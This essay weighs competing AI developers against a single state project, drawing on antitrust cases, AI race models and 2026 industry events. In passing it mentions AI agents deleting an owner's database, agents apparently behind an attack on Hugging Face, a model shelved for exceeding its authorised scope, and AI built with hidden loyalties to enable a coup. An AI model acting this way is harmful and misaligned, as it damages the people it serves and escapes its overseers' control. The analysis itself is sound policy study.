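The Justice Department has asked courts to break up Google in two cases. In the case about advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised the software that websites use to sell advertising space and the exchange where the space is auctioned. The department asked her to order Google to sell the exchange. The situation resembled the Bell case because one company controlled two neighbouring stages with a recognisable line between them. At closing arguments that November, Brinkema worried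 that a sale would take too long, since it would have to wait for Google's appeal, while rules on conduct could start sooner.

In the search case, the Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and, if other measures failed, its Android operating system. Judge Amit Mehta refused both in September 2025. He cited the new competition from chatbots, and also found that Google had broken the law through exclusive contracts that it had not used Chrome or Android to impose. A court that follows his reasoning in an AI case would look for a link between the illegal conduct and the business it is asked to split off.

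Mehta banned the exclusive contracts, including those for Google's AI app Gemini, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. He later set a one-year limit on contracts that make Google the default choice. Google must supply its index data at marginal cost, and a technical committee will help supervise this. McNish expects long disputes over what the marginal cost is. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to delay the data sharing. The Justice Department appealed in February.

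The order may do more for AI companies than for ordinary search engines. In 2024, OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results to improve ChatGPT, and Google refused. AI developers can now apply to become qualified competitors.

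## Whether more competition makes dangerous AI safer

The Bell precedent favours several AI developers, while the atomic precedent favours one. The judges in the two Bell cases did not have to consider whether a rival telephone company might cause a catastrophe. Congress did have to consider catastrophe in 1946, and it allowed no competition in fissile material.

Competition makes many products safer. Mark Zuckerberg argues that AI laboratories have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. His argument is plausible for faults that hurt the buyer, such as an agent deleting its owner's database, but much less plausible for faults that hurt strangers, as happened at Hugging Face.

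### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

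A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the teams' "enmity". Enmity is 0 if teams don't care who wins and 1 if they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains d × s × e/µ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by d. That costs it d/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

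s = µ/(e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the chance is 80%. A single team takes every precaution because it has no rivals.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team wins, and at full enmity its safety level equals its lead over the second-strongest team. That lead averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the risk rises from 67% to 83%. The table gives the risk for µ = 1.

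| Teams | Full enmity, capabilities unknown | Full enmity, capabilities known | Half enmity, capabilities unknown | Half enmity, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

More teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams. The effect depends on µ, which is high when skill matters much more than cutting corners. At half enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5% if µ is 6, but raises it from 56% to 72% if µ is 1. Nobody knows how high µ is for AI.

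### What the result depends on

Several assumptions drive these numbers:

- The first team to finish ends the race. Real AI companies have kept a lead for months at most, and their later models matter too.
- Safety always costs speed. Some safety work also makes a model more useful, since customers want one that reliably follows instructions.
- A disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A company that suffered most from its own accidents would have another reason to be careful.
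- No regulator, court or customer punishes a careless team.
- A team that takes full precautions never has a disaster. The perfect record of a single developer is therefore built into the model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a country might gain by slowing down. People may also respond less calmly than the teams in the model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had volunteers play a two-player race of uncertain length and found that falling behind led players to develop AI less safely.

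Risk also rises with the number of competitors in a more elaborate model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four. If a rule sets the same pace for all three laboratories in the first case, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

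Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then chose a strength of competition that would make three laboratories race at that speed. His figures are therefore not evidence of how dangerous AI is. They are more useful for comparing policies, although these comparisons also depend on his assumptions. When he starts from a 25% risk, the common rule still lowers it, to about 4%.

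He also finds that the race would stop if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. This would go much further than the 1956 decree, which freed only Bell's old patents. In the 2013 model, teams are less careful when they know how close a rival is, but those teams don't share their discoveries. His calculation leaves out foreign developers and criminals, who would also get the discoveries.

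### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise and gave its competitors' progress as one reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. This closely resembles the racing model with known capabilities, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that in July senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Companies and their staff have an interest in blaming competitors, but here they also acted as the model predicts.

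Two companies did slow down on their own that summer, which fits the model less well. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI shelved a model due for release in October because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

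The model leaves out a private reason OpenAI had to be careful, which is that the attack had embarrassed it more than its competitors. But the August pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing its next AI model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after it restarted the large training run. Companies evidently slow down after accidents that hurt them, but it is harder to tell whether they would slow down for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

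Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the three steps proposed in Amodei's September essay. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. This is the only step that involves no agreement between competitors, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software by itself would have to pass further safety tests before its developer continued. The companies might also limit the computing power used for training, or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step would be cooperation with other governments.

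### May competitors agree to slow down?

Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also called xAI). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, citing company heads' public replies to Amodei on the day he published the essay. The subscribers accept that each company may legally slow down on its own. A few approving replies are weak evidence of an agreement, but the lawsuit shows why company lawyers are nervous.

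American courts condemn an agreement between competitors that does nothing but limit output, whatever the justification. They judge most other forms of cooperation by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a joint promise to slow down could count as a limit on output. Joint safety research is much easier to defend in court if each company still sets its own timetable.

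Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already chosen competition. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling may also stop agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. No court has yet tested his argument in a case about AI.

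The European Commission fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on reducing emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that set safety standards together could also agree to do no more than the law requires.

Congress and the antitrust agencies have protected some cooperation. A 1984 law, since extended to standard-setting, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, which weighs its effects on competition, and can limit damages. In 2014 the agencies announced that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law the next year. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. The agencies withdrew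 their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by this summer, according to AI Central's blog post *The "Safety" Cartel*.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, Law360 reports. Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026). Nearly all the experts the Chamber consulted in November opposed a special exemption, but many wanted official guidance. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. The division can also tell companies by letter, in advance, whether it would sue over a particular plan, but customers could still sue.

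Even with an exemption from antitrust law, each company could gain by secretly speeding up while the others kept their word. A law that set one limit for everybody would work better, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring and the government can punish those that cheat.

### What the White House accord changes

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and the companies do not have to publish what the auditors find.

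The accord does not limit speed, and only Congress could suspend the Sherman Act. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may itself raise antitrust concerns. His model suggests that if every laboratory devoted 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5%, without a speed limit, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, because the laboratories would offset part of the gain by racing faster. With a common speed limit as well, the risk would fall to about 4%.

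A laboratory that slows down alone does little better in the same model. If one of three laboratories adopted the pace best for all, the other two would slow only slightly, and the risk would be 57%.

### The case against a single project

The racing model makes a single developer look safest because the only danger it includes is haste. The Atomic Energy Commission had no American competitor in 1954, yet it still misjudged the power of the bomb it tested at Bikini.

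In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought were uncertain how merging Western AI developers would affect racing. Western companies would no longer race one another, but China might race harder against an American state project. The 2013 formula shows how a merger could increase the risk. If three developers in two countries feel half enmity, the risk is 33% when µ = 1 and capabilities are unknown. If governments merged them into two national projects with full enmity, the risk would rise to 50%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in such a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

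Hadshar and Davidson were also unsure whether a single project would be more secure than several. It would have fewer sites to guard and more help from the state, but it would attract the best spies, and one theft would give a foreign government the world's most capable model. With several developers, a thief can choose the one with the weakest security, but the others may still have models good enough to defend against the stolen one.

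If banks, hospitals and the armed forces all relied on a single project's model, an error in it could also affect them all. When AT&T's network failed in 1990, some customers got their calls through by using a competitor's network.

Outsiders also find faults that a developer misses. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. A secret government project might have classified the discovery, just as the Commission concealed its human experiments. But a state monopoly can create rivals inside itself. In 1952 the Commission opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two laboratories still review each other's work. Such review helps with technical mistakes, but much less with problems caused by the owner of both laboratories.

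Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how someone might use that power to seize a country. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials, and it can fail if enough of them refuse, but advanced AI could do their work. The people controlling the AI might openly build it to obey one leader, or give it a hidden loyalty that survived when the army adopted it. They might also reserve for themselves unmatched abilities in areas such as hacking and military planning. With a single project, nobody outside it would have a comparable model to detect or resist the plot.

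Having several companies reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because the head of one company could still attempt the same thing if that company pulled far enough ahead.

### Can Congress and the courts check a public project?

Supporters of public control answer that a government agency is subject to more outside checks than a private company is. Congress can cut off its funding and remove a president, and courts can stop unlawful acts. Truman returned the steel mills he had seized as soon as the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1952.

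The atomic record is less reassuring. Congress's Joint Committee mostly demanded more bombs, and secrecy limited what the courts could review.

Congress and the courts also depend on people to carry out their orders and to refuse unlawful orders. If AI did the work of those people, a president might be able to ignore the kind of ruling that Truman had to accept. The safeguards would therefore have to be in the AI systems as well as in the law. Congress could require models to refuse unlawful orders, and inspectors from outside the project could test them for hidden loyalties. Congress could impose the same rules on private companies, so these safeguards are not a reason to choose public ownership.

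### Three combinations

Neither precedent has to be copied whole.

| Arrangement | From atomic energy | From the Bell System | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several licensed developers and a safety regulator | Licences, and a regulator with no duty to promote the industry | Competition under published technical standards | The regulator must measure the safety of models that change every few months |
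| Companies running state-owned facilities | State ownership with contractor operation | More than one supplier | The state sets the pace and controls every operator |
| Chips, cloud and models under separate owners, with safety duties for each | Control of an essential input | Structural separation | Nobody is responsible for the whole system |

Licensing several developers could make their number matter less. In the 2013 model, if the law required every team to choose a safety level of at least 0.9, the risk would be at most 10% whether two teams competed or five. The regulator would have to catch teams that cheated. It would also have to tell whether a real AI system met the 0.9 level, which nobody can yet measure.

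The bills before Congress would require less than a licence. The FRONTIER Act covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. One of its sponsors has revised it so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A draft bill from Anthropic would require registered evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the department could block a model only by convincing a federal judge that the model could soon cause losses above $1 billion, or kill or badly hurt over 50 people.

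A company must satisfy the regulator before it can run a nuclear reactor, but under Anthropic's draft the government would have to prove the danger. The draft also relies on a department that promotes American business, which could recreate the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting and regulating an industry. But its rules would cover only the largest developers, so they would not keep start-ups out. The new Democratic majorities in Congress will probably press for a law on frontier models, though Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the outcome uncertain under divided government.

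*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that joined would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Companies could also use the certifiers to share safety information that antitrust law makes risky to exchange directly. Since developers could choose their certifier, the certifiers might compete by being lenient. The proposal includes safeguards against this, but the government would need enough expertise of its own to notice when a certifier was too lenient.

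If the state owned the largest training centres and hired two or three companies to run them, it could order them all to slow down, and they wouldn't need an antitrust exemption to comply. The companies could check one another's models, as Livermore and Los Alamos check each other's weapon designs. But a government that feared China might order them to speed up. It might also have to rely on the companies for the facts, as the Defense Department relied on AT&T when opposing the Bell breakup. Whoever controlled the government would also control every frontier model, so this arrangement does the least to prevent a seizure of power.

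Separating the layers of the industry would give outsiders a reason to report a dangerous developer. A cloud company that owns a quarter of a developer loses money if it reports a suspicious training run, while an independent one loses at most a customer. Chip makers could keep a register of large buyers, cloud companies could report large training runs, and developers could test the finished models. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that the basic layers are stable enough to regulate and that rules set in advance would work better than lawsuits.

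Congress would probably have to order the separation, because courts have been reluctant to do so. On September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema declined to make Google sell its advertising exchange. She instead ordered changes to its conduct and six years of outside oversight, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

Separate owners could each assume that someone else was watching. The Bell decree dealt with a similar problem by requiring the local companies to provide one point of contact for emergencies. AI would need an office that could order a cloud company to stop a training run at once. Separation would also not reduce the number of developers racing, and might increase it if independent cloud companies rented computers to newcomers on equal terms.
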